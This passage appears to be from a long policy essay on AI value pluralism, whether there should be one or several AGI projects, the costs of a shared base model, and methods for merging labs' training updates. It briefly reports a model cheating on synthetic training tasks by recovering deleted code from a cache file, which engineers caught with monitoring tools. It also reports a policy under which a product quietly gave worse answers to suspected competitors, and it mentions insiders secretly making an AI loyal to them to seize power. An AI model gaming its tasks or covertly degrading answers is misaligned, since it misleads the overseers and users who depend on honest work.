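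The argument from risk is that if a lab has only one constitution and part of it turns out badly, every copy of its model will behave badly in the same situations. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a stronger version, from a paper in PNAS Nexus. Hector Zenil and his co-authors argue mathematically that any AI powerful enough to count as AGI will do things its makers did not plan for, so nobody can guarantee perfect alignment. They would rather have an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values, which may be wise but doesn't follow from the mathematics. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they don't give every bridge a different safety standard. An ecosystem helps if its members keep one another in check, but having more of them also raises the chance that at least one is dangerous, as in Scher's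 urn.

Legitimacy concerns who chooses a model's values. Kevin Frazier considers AI constitutions too important to leave to the labs (*A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, 2026) and suggests giving the job to a public council (*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, 2026). But if a council picked one constitution for everybody, it would still disappoint the people it outvoted, whereas they could use a different one if several were available.

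Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that disappointment in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They tested how 23 frontier models rank safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity by default, and asked 1,649 people in the United States to make trade-offs between the same five values. Every value had supporters, and the largest group made up less than a third of the participants. They then calculated "regret", roughly how far the best available model falls short of what a person wants. Two hypothetical models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, gave 47% less average regret than all 23 real ones. Adding three such specialised models cut average regret by up to 81%, and by up to 64% for the worst-served group.

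This supports variety in values but casts some doubt on the idea that separate development will produce it. The 23 models came from several competing labs, yet they still served many people poorly. Two deliberately different models did better, and they could just as well share a base. However, the result comes from one country and from choices between abstract values. People who favour honesty on a questionnaire might not like using a model that puts honesty before everything else.

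The claim that variety creates value of its own is harder to test. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* compares AI to people, who follow strict ethics in high-stakes professions but develop different moral temperaments in daily life. It argues that general-purpose AIs should differ in the same way, within firm legal limits. For example, a woman deciding whether to move her elderly father into her home might learn more from hearing both an adviser who stresses her independence and one who stresses family duty than from hearing either alone.

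How much variety helps also depends on which values it adds. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this with a toy model of people who hold power. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, "easygoers" care less and less about extra resources once they have some, and "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. A few bodhisattvas among easygoers could do a lot of good with little loss to anyone, but a few rivals among bodhisattvas would lead to a fight over resources.

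Variety also counters entrenchment by keeping alternatives in use, so that people can compare them and change their minds. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes another remedy, revising the document. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the public would help revise the rest over time. The maintainer of a shared base could do this too, if it was willing to reopen the text and the members adopted each new version.

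So *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues much more clearly against uniform values than against a common base. It proposes that each lab make many AIs, and a lab is unlikely to pretrain a new model for each one. Aster and Birch could start from the same W and give their products quite different characters.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this set-up on a small scale. They took one model that had been trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples written under four constitutions, each drawn from an ethical system. They were investigating the hypothesis that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines some of them. If that is correct, one base model already contains the material for many temperaments. But four constitutions are far fewer than a thousand, and all the versions might still share some leanings from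 the base.

### One project or several

*Should there be just one western AGI project* considers merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader, which is more drastic than sharing a base model. But in the discussion of the essay, one of its writers explained that "centralised" means only one project does pretraining. By that definition, a base shared by all the frontier labs would count as centralised even if every lab did its own post-training, so the essay's objections apply at least in part.

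Its main argument is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one company, while fewer people outside it would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems because no rival could win customers with better ones, so everyone else might be left with much weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. At worst, a small group inside the project could secretly make the AI loyal to them and use it to seize power.

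With a shared base, Aster and Birch would still compete for customers, so both would want to sell the best product they could make, and both would employ people who could inspect W. But they would gradually lose the ability to pretrain. A lab that came to distrust the maintainer after five years could keep its last copy of W, but it would no longer have a team that knew how to build the next one. This loss of skill is probably the best reason to keep several bases, even if one would be cheaper.

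The essay suggests limiting the project to pretraining and safety tests to reduce such dangers. A comment on the essay describes a "Pre-Training Project" whose models more than five companies would tune and sell. Strict rules would ban the project from selling, lobbying or any other activity, though according to the comment, someone needs to work out whether such limits would hold. The rules would also let the project make AI agents for AI research, so it would still have very capable systems. A more general problem, according to the essay, is that a government can repeal rules like these, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive.

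The essay argues that competition can improve safety, even though it also encourages labs to cut corners. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The evidence on customers is discouraging. One critic noted in a later comment that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many consumers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the essay's writers agreed.

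Separate labs also try different designs. The commenters argued over nuclear fusion, where many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s before most public money went to ever larger versions of one reactor design, the tokamak. Some blamed that choice for decades of slow progress, while others thought fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics. One commenter estimated from Wikipedia that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs. Investors evidently still think those designs are worth trying, though that doesn't prove the designs would have worked.

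*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) made a similar complaint about AI, arguing that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had drawn attention away from other traditions such as symbolic logic. It warned that fields with less data, such as education, might end up without AI that suited them. Its doubts about what deep learning could do now look dated, but its worry about lost alternatives holds up better and would be more serious if every lab had to accept the architecture of one base model.

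Several labs also have several chances to solve alignment, which was the reply to Scher's urn. If each of n labs independently has a probability p of finding a reliable method, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, the chance that at least one of five labs succeeds is 67%. But the formula also supports Scher's argument, because if each lab has a 5% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of five builds one is 23%.

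One critic applied the same calculation to theft, using numbers the critic admitted were made up. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, but a 33% chance against each of three because they must divide their effort. At least one theft would then succeed 70% of the time. One of the essay's writers replied that the American government could probably protect two to five projects to a very high standard, in which case the extra targets would matter less.

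Forethought's researchers think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They say they could be wrong if, for instance, only a single project could be made secure, regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or China did not speed up in response. They also put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%.

The best reply in the discussion is about that last number. Who holds power matters only if people still control the AI. Someone who thinks AI is likely to seize control will care mainly about how careful the first project is, and may prefer a single project because it is easier to stop. One of the essay's writers later said that two projects would probably be better than either one or six, so even this defence of several projects supports only a few.

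### Separate models that work together

There is also a technical case for several models. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single language model covers all the data, skills and people it is supposed to cover. In November 2024, for example, different models led on following instructions, on question answering and mathematical reasoning, and on a set of difficult text and algorithm tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the example shows only that one model won't necessarily lead on every test.

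A lab can train its model further to fill a gap, but this may damage the model's other skills. Some data should stay out of training because it is private or under copyright. Feng and colleagues also doubt that commercial labs have much incentive to serve groups that bring little profit. They suggest combining models instead, and sort the methods for doing so into four levels. The last column of the table matters most for a shared base.

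| Level | How the models work together | Can their bases differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A program sends each question to the most suitable model | Yes |
| Text | Models check, criticise or build on each other's answers | Yes |
| Predictions | Software combines their probabilities for each next token | Usually only if they split text into the same tokens |
| Weights | Developers merge the models or join parts of them | Sometimes, but much more easily if they share an ancestor |

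At the first level, a clinic could send programming questions to Aster's model and medical ones to Birch's. It could also try a cheap model first and pass the question to a stronger one if the answer looked doubtful, which saves money on easy questions but adds delay on hard ones. At the second level, Birch's model might review a dosage calculator that Aster's model wrote. This works even with closed models, but it costs more to run, and a mistake in one model's answer can cause errors in the next.

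At the third level, one common method multiplies the probabilities that the models give to each token and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a general model gives 60% to a dose of "50" and 40% to "5", while a medical model gives 10% and 90%. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to about 14% and 86%. The combined result favors "5" because the medical model's probabilities are much more lopsided than the general model's.

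These methods let labs combine their strengths without building one model together. They don't show that the labs need different bases, and combining predictions or weights is easier when the models share one. The case for separate bases is clearer when labs check each other's work. If Birch's model inherited the same false belief about a medicine as Aster's, it would be a poor reviewer of the dosage calculator. Experiments can measure how often such shared mistakes happen.

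### A research commons beside the labs

Most of these arguments assume that several organisations can afford to work near the frontier. In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, warned in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that very few can. Even the universities that produced much of the underlying research can't access the best systems built on it.

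Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but opposes letting a few companies decide who may work on it. He cites an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could quietly give worse answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

Konwinski wants an open research commons with frontier-scale computing, access to leading models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. It would not need to match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new architectures, alignment techniques and evaluations that richer labs overlook. That sometimes happens, but some safety problems may appear only in the largest models, and a commons that couldn't train those would need the labs' permission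 to study theirs. Konwinski asks for this access but doesn't explain why the labs would grant it.

Like a shared base, the commons would pool resources, but it would add another research centre and leave the existing labs separate. Konwinski's historical examples fit this arrangement well. The internet grew on common protocols that let separate networks exchange data, and thousands of companies built different products on them. He also credits aviation's progress to people who could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Airlines and manufacturers learn from published accident reports, yet Boeing and Airbus still design their own aircraft.

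### Sharing less than the weights

Labs could copy that pattern by sharing data, tests and safety methods while each trains its own base model, so that any lab could leave without losing its model. Aster and Birch might split the cost of a clean collection of Tamil medical texts, run the same tests for dangerous skills, and tell each other how they stopped their models from following instructions hidden in documents. They might also license each other's inventions through a patent pool.

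*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists things that companies could disclose before a frontier training run, either publicly or only to trusted parties such as their home governments:

- when training should begin and end
- how much computing it will use
- what the pretraining data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the company guards against poisoned data
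- how capable the model should be, and what risks that brings

A rival or a government could use this information to prepare for a dangerous model without anyone having to hand over weights. But knowing the expected capability of an unreleased model is also commercially valuable, which is presumably one reason to restrict some of the list to trusted parties.

*Should there be just one western AGI project* suggests requiring the leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. Rivals would get a useful base model, but not the newest one. A commenter on the essay preferred a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition would coordinate the development of several AGIs, training them at the same time on separate computing clusters. There would still be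 more than one system, but less pressure to race.

Labs that pretrain on the same data may end up with models that are less independent than they expect. If the false claim about the two medicines were in the shared collection, Aster's and Birch's models would both learn it, even if the labs shared no weights. To make their models more independent, the labs would also need to use some different data and methods, and each difference would reduce the saving.

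The labs would lose the largest saving, because each would still pay for its own pretraining. Birch might get better data and tests from such an arrangement, but it would still need someone else's base model if it couldn't afford to pretrain one alone.

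## How much money and computing a shared base would save

The savings from a shared base depend on what share of a lab's spending goes to pretraining, and that share is probably smaller than talk of billion-dollar training runs suggests.

### Which costs a base can share

Developing and running a model has four main costs:

1. **The final pretraining run** turns the chosen design and data into the finished base.
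2. **Experiments** come before it. Engineers train many smaller models to find out which designs, data mixtures and settings work, and some larger trials fail or never reach the public.
3. **Post-training** follows, with experiments of its own.
4. **Serving** means running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Every answer takes computing power, so this cost grows with use.

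Labs that share a base model can split the first two costs. Aster would still have to train its coding agent and Birch its medical assistant, and both would have to pay for the computers they use to serve customers.

Suppose N members share a cost S equally. Alone, each would have paid S. Together, each pays S/N, plus an amount K that joint work adds to its costs. So each member saves:

S − (S/N + K) = S(1 − 1/N) − K

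K includes the cost of meetings, design compromises, and redoing a derivative whenever a new base comes out. It can also include a higher serving bill. If the members settle on a base twice as large as Birch needs, Birch pays for the extra computing every time a nurse asks a question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a development budget of 100, excluding serving. Each spends 10 on the final pretraining run, 30 on experiments for the base, and 60 on post-training and everything else. If they split only the cost of the run equally, each saves 10 × 4/5 = 8. If they also split the cost of the experiments, each saves 40 × 4/5 = 32. The table shows what each lab would still spend, not counting K.

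| What the labs share | Alone | Each of 5 members | Each of 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 100 | 92 | 91 |
| Final run and base experiments | 100 | 68 | 64 |

A company that took up the offer Lambert imagines in Interconnects would pay a tenth of the cost of the run, which in this example is 1 instead of 10. It would still need to spend another 90 before it had a product to sell, so its total cost would fall only from 100 to 91.

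The first few partners bring most of the saving. When S is 40, each member saves 20 in a group of two, 32 in a group of five and 39.2 in a group of fifty. A sixth member would save each of the first five only about 1.3 more, so if meeting its requirements adds more than that to K, the existing members are worse off for admitting it. On cost alone, a few similar companies might do better than a large consortium.

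That reasoning applies to companies that could each have paid S alone. Birch could not, so joining doesn't save it S. Instead, it pays a membership fee for a better base than it could have made. If it would otherwise have downloaded a free model, the fee is a new expense.

### What the labs spend

Epoch AI, a research institute, broke down OpenAI's spending for 2024. The figures are dated, but few other breakdowns are as detailed. OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving its models to users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

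These numbers are rough. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the runs. For the biggest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying all the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

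In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in Hong Kong. They estimated what it cost to train the models each company released and compared that with the bill. Final runs came to 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video models. Leaving those models out lowers it to about 12%, but this understates the share because the total still includes the experiments for them.

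In all three cases the "final run" includes post-training, so the part that a shared base could replace is smaller still. If five companies like the OpenAI of 2024 had shared their final pretraining runs, each would have saved less than 8% of its $5 billion in research computing, or less than $400 million, before K. That is a lot of money, but it would not have changed who could afford to compete with OpenAI.

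Sharing the experiments could save several times as much, but nobody outside the labs knows how many of them are for the base model. Epoch AI's categories don't separate trials of a pretraining mixture from trials of a reinforcement-learning method. The figure of 30 in the invented example could be 15 or 50 in a real lab.

Experiments are also harder to share than a training run. They give a lab knowledge, such as which data mixture still works at a hundred times the scale. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A leading lab therefore has good reason to keep its findings secret, even if pooling them would save it money. A lab further behind would gain less from pooling than the formula suggests, since it already gets some of the findings free from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of rivals'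 models.

If followers save on experiments in this way, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly say that three companies are too few to settle the question.

Newer accounts show much larger sums in less detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free use of its model, Claude. The outlet estimates that this leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

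Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this spending went on training runs. If the share was a tenth, as at OpenAI two years earlier, the runs cost about $600 million in six months, but this is a weak guess because it relies on figures from a different company and year. Lambert says relevant models are coming to cost billions, which may well be right for the largest runs. But he doesn't break the cost down, and a figure for a whole model may include the experiments and post-training.

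OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked to a journalist, give an idea of which costs a shared base wouldn't reduce. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, lists $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly serving models, and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing. The last two total more than $13 billion, and OpenAI would have had to pay nearly all of that no matter who had trained its base model.

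### The shift towards reinforcement learning

OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Labs then shifted to training existing base models much further with reinforcement learning.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, claims that OpenAI made o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series from a single base, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If that is correct, OpenAI was already spreading the cost of one base over several flagship models. A lab that pretrains less often has a smaller S in a given year, so it would save less by sharing a base with partners.

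Two theoretical and small-scale studies from 2026 disagree about how the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning should change next. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models, some with only 20 million weights, on varying amounts of each, then fitted curves to the results to work out the best way to divide a computing budget. With a small budget, more pretraining was the better choice, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget.

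*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best split of a training budget from a simplified mathematical model. In this model, pretraining gets the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls. Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning a better use of the fine-tuning budget. Neither study measured a frontier lab, and a curve from a model with 20 million weights may not hold for one with a trillion. The first study suggests that a shared base would cover a smaller share of the total cost as budgets grow, but the second suggests that this decline would eventually stop.

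Pretraining may also be growing again. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has solved the problems that held back its pretraining. Epoch AI said in 2025 that larger training runs could return once labs had more computing to spare.

Prime Intellect considers post-training harder than pretraining, but it sells a hosted post-training service and so has an interest in this being true. The practice environments it publishes let companies share some post-training costs, but they work with any base model, so companies don't need a shared base to get that saving.

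### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is the best-documented test of what a company still has to pay for when another company supplies the base. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from Moonshot AI. Cursor did not at first emphasise this origin. Moonshot confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

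Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from an existing base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor compared possible bases on their knowledge of code, how well they predicted its private code, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps serving costs down. Cursor then continued the pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks, and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions.

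Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Its predecessor scored 44.2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 63.9. A company should do well on a test it wrote from its own engineers' work, so the comparison with rivals is weaker evidence than the gain over the predecessor. Still, Cursor roughly matched the leading coding models of the time without pretraining a base from scratch.

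Building on Kimi still took Cursor a lot of computing. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, estimated that about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi and that Cursor did the rest through fine-tuning and continued training, according to The Decoder. Fine-tuning isn't pretraining, so he probably meant a quarter of all the computing that went into the model. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May and was built on the same Kimi weights, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the total computing.

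If both figures refer to total computing, Kimi's share fell from 25% to 15% while the amount of computing in Kimi stayed the same. For every unit of computing in the base, Cursor added 3 units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5. A company in that position would still have to supply most of the computing even if it got its base for free. However, these shares count only the computing that went into the finished model. They leave out the experiments Moonshot ran before it could train Kimi. Cursor benefited from those too, so the 15% figure understates what it saved.

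Some of the extra work went into harder practice tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The model found ways to cheat on some of them. It once recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file instead of rewriting it, and engineers needed monitoring tools to catch this. Every member that trains an agent this intensively would probably need similar tools and people, whatever base it started from.

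The quality of the base still matters. Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of continued pretraining and then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards. Labs sharing a weak base could therefore spend more on extra post-training than they saved on pretraining, or end up with worse products for the same money.

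Cursor had a commercial reason to accept the expense. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models, which The Decoder argues left it little room to set its own prices. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* rates Composer 2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Cursor also specialised the model in code and may have accepted a thinner margin, so the price difference doesn't measure how much the base saved.

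Cursor's use of Kimi partly weakens the cost argument for a shared base. Moonshot had already paid for Kimi, so Cursor avoided all of S, apart from any fees. As one of five equal members of a shared base, it would have avoided only four fifths of S and would also have had to pay K. As long as good open models keep being released, a company that cares only about cost does better to use them than to join a shared base.

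### Smaller bills or larger runs

Labs might put the savings into a more expensive base instead of keeping them. The five invented labs that each spend 40 on a base could build one together for 40 in total and save 32 each. They could also keep spending 40 each and build one with a budget of 200, which none of them could have afforded alone. Project Tapestry's members hope for something like the second result, since most of them could never have trained a frontier model by themselves.

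The leading labs would probably spend the savings too, because they seem to be expanding their work rather than trying to do a fixed amount for less money. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year was nearly four times that of a year earlier.

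Anthropic says in its filing that it treats its chips as one pool for training, research and serving, and that "customer demand exceeds available compute". If a shared base freed a thousand chips, Anthropic could use them to serve customers it was turning away or to run more experiments. Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter.

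Anthropic would also find it hard to cut its computing bill quickly. It has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, and it owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computing. For years, a cheaper base model would mostly change what Anthropic does with its chips.

Cursor did the same on a smaller scale. After building two models from Kimi's weights, it announced that it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. It is hard to say whether the money Cursor had saved contributed to this decision. Access to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which Cursor says has the equivalent of a million NVIDIA H100 chips, may explain more. But starting from a borrowed base did not lead Cursor to spend less on training.

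Labs that shared a base could put the computing they saved on pretraining into larger bases and longer reinforcement learning, so powerful systems might arrive sooner than they would have otherwise. This matters most to people who want a shared base for safety. A group that wanted the savings to slow AI development would need a separate agreement on how much computing its members may use.

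## Whether members' improvements can be merged back

The savings in the last section come from building a base once and sharing the cost. Project Tapestry's planners also hope that each member's own training will improve the base for everyone else. If Birch, the hypothetical maker of medical assistants, improved its copy's Tamil, the next base would also be better at Tamil, and Aster would get that improvement for free.

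AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* (2026) describes a plan to train the shared base model in rounds. In each round, members train copies of the same base on their own data and return their updates. The project then reviews the updates and merges them into the base for the next round.

### A rule for merging

The simplest way to merge applies one formula to every weight in the model:

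new base = old base + step size × weighted average of the updates

Suppose one of the numbers in the base is 1.0. Aster's training moves it to 1.4, an update of +0.4, and Birch's moves it to 0.8, an update of −0.2. If both updates count equally, their average is +0.1, and with a step size of 1 the number in the new base is 1.1.

The maintainer can adjust how much each update counts and how far the base moves. If Aster trained on three times as much data, its update might count three times as much, which gives 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.25 and a new value of 1.25. A step size of a half would move the base less, to 1.05 in the original example.

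Changes in opposite directions at least partly cancel. If Birch had moved the number to 0.6, the base would have stayed at 1.0. The formula also doesn't measure which change was better, even though Birch's may have corrected a dangerous dose while Aster's made some code slightly tidier.

Averaging can fail even when the labs want the same output, because the effect of each weight in a model depends on the others. For example, a toy model might have two weights, both starting at 1, and output their product. Both labs want an output of 4. Aster raises the first weight to 4, and Birch raises the second to 4. Each lab's model now outputs 4, but averaging the two models gives two weights of 2.5 and an output of 6.25.

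This problem almost disappears if the labs merge earlier. Suppose they stop when their outputs reach 1.1, with weights of 1.1 and 1 at Aster and 1 and 1.1 at Birch. Averaging gives two weights of 1.05 and an output of 1.1025, which is very close to the 1.1 each lab had reached. They can then train a little more and merge again. Small, frequent merges are generally safer than one merge at the end, but they require more communication.

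### How rarely a training run can merge

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips in one building exchange results after every step over fast cables. Sites on different continents can't do this. At two bytes per weight, an update for a trillion-weight model is about 2 terabytes, which would take almost half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested how much of this exchange a run can do without. In their main experiment at Google DeepMind, eight workers (separate groups of chips) started from the same partly trained model, which had 150 million weights. Each trained its copy for 500 steps on its own share of a large collection of web text. The system then merged the eight updates and sent the result back to each worker for the next round of training. There were 128 rounds in total.

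They scored the results by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 is roughly like guessing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges | Time | Computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times as much data per step, shared among machines | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
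| DiLoCo with eight workers | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than training with constant exchange between workers, using one five-hundredth of the communication. When the workers merged every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

Douillard and colleagues sorted the text into clusters of similar documents and gave each of the eight workers a different cluster. With a random split, the model learned faster at first, but the final results were about the same.

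Plain averaging, however, performed poorly. The best version used momentum, so each merge also carried forward part of the change from earlier merges. This builds up changes that recur and tends to cancel those that keep reversing direction. Adding workers also helped only up to a point. Going from eight workers to sixty-four took eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This is a little discouraging for a consortium that wants tens of members, though each real member might bring data that the others lack.

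The experiment is stronger evidence about training in separate places than about merging work from separate labs. All eight workers learned to predict the next token, on text from one collection, with settings that one team had chosen, whereas Aster and Birch want different things from their models. The largest model tested also had only 400 million weights. Performance did improve with size, though, and Douillard and colleagues suspect that averaging causes less interference in larger models.

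Later work has studied DiLoCo at larger sizes and modified its method. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derives scaling laws for DiLoCo, which are formulas for how results change with size, and concludes that it scales reliably and robustly. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lets sites communicate while they train. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, by Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, tests more elaborate ways to combine the updates.

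Flower Labs (2025), a member of Tapestry's consortium, reports that in October 2024 it trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch by merging updates from separate holders of data. It also notes that decentralised reinforcement learning had reached 72 billion weights by May 2025, but those runs started from centrally pretrained bases. Larger runs may have followed, but 7 billion is less than a hundredth of the trillion weights that NVIDIA's employees expect the largest Nemotron 4 to have.

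### Merging specialists

Averaging also dilutes whatever only one member has learned. Suppose only Birch, out of fifty members, trains on Tamil medical texts. If all updates count equally, a change that only Birch makes is divided by fifty, so +0.4 becomes +0.008. The maintainer could raise the step size, but this would magnify everyone else's changes too.

*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of members with different aims. It applies the cycle to fine-tuning: contributors tune copies of one model on different tasks, fuse the results, and tune again from the fused model. Because the cycle repeats, each task can affect the shared model more than once.

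Colin Raffel, one of the paper's co-authors, goes further and proposes that communities develop AI models the way they develop open-source software. In a talk he gave before GPT-5 was released, Raffel complained that developers improve a model by replacing it with a bigger one built from scratch. He would prefer a collection of thousands of specialised models that people keep adding to and recombining, with software that picks the right models for each request. He called the talk mostly speculative and acknowledged that his plan might be as misguided as the current approach.

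A common base makes the specialists in this plan much easier to store and pass around, though they don't need to share one. Raffel's group developed a method called IA3 that leaves the base unchanged and learns a few lists of multipliers, which strengthen or weaken signals inside it. The base in his example, T0, takes up tens of gigabytes, while a set of multipliers takes up a few megabytes. Ten thousand specialists would therefore add tens of gigabytes, about as much as one more copy of the base.

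Aster and Birch could keep such add-ons side by side with no risk of cancelling each other's work. But Birch's Tamil add-on would help Aster only when the software selected it, and the base model itself would not improve. A few megabytes also probably could not hold everything a lab teaches a coding agent in months of reinforcement learning. Raffel's evidence was that tuned specialist models beat GPT-3 on fairly narrow language tests, and he acknowledged even then that the comparison was out of date.

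The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partners built something between an add-on and a full merge. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers of a model contain several alternative blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, picks the best few, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores:

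output = sum over the chosen experts of (share from the router × expert's output)

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo's data owners instead train one expert each, without showing anyone their data. At first the team simply let each owner continue training on its own data, but the experts drifted so far apart that they were hard to merge. The method that worked gives everybody a common partner:

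1. Each owner starts from the same public model and makes a second copy of its expert blocks.
2. The owner freezes the original blocks and the layers that the experts share.
3. It trains only the copy, so the new expert learns to work alongside the frozen one.
4. It also trains a row of numbers that tells the router which tokens suit its expert.
5. The maintainer puts all the experts into one model and stacks the rows to form the router.

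Members train their experts separately, so the router is never trained to choose between them. The team therefore lowered every new expert's score slightly, so that the router picks it over the public expert only when its score is clearly higher. If Aster and Birch were members, the router would ideally send a question about a Tamil prescription to Birch's expert and a broken program to Aster's, so neither member's improvement would weaken the other's.

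Shi and colleagues combined a public web collection with seven specialised sets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, and tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. On average, the combined model scored 41% better than the public model, in relative terms, and 10.1% better than earlier merging methods. It also beat a standard mixture of experts that had access to all the data and used the same amount of computing. On some tests, using several experts together helped even though no single expert did.

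This is the best evidence that separate organisations could pool what they learn, but one team ran everything, and the private datasets were mostly stand-ins made from public text. Every new member also makes the model bigger. The 37-billion-weight version uses 20 billion for each token, so cooperating would raise the members' cost of serving customers. The public model also has to stay as it is, because if the maintainer replaced it, the owners would probably have to retrain their experts.

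### Project Tapestry's first runs

Tapestry plans to merge members' updates into the base itself. In *Consortium Training*, Wampler (2026), who helps lead the architecture, compares the project to how phones learn to recognise faces. Millions of phones train on photos that never leave them, and send back only the changes to the model. Tapestry would have tens of members, each with far more computing power, and they would train for longer between merges. A central site would coordinate them and do training of its own. Wampler calls this design "N+1", for N members and one centre.

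At the Paris workshop he argued that, besides an averaging formula, the project needs a versioned history of who contributed what, rules for reviewing contributions, and a decision on how long each cycle should last.

In September, the project reported two joint training experiments, together called Milestone Zero. According to the AI Alliance, BharatGen in India ran one of them with Monash University in Australia.

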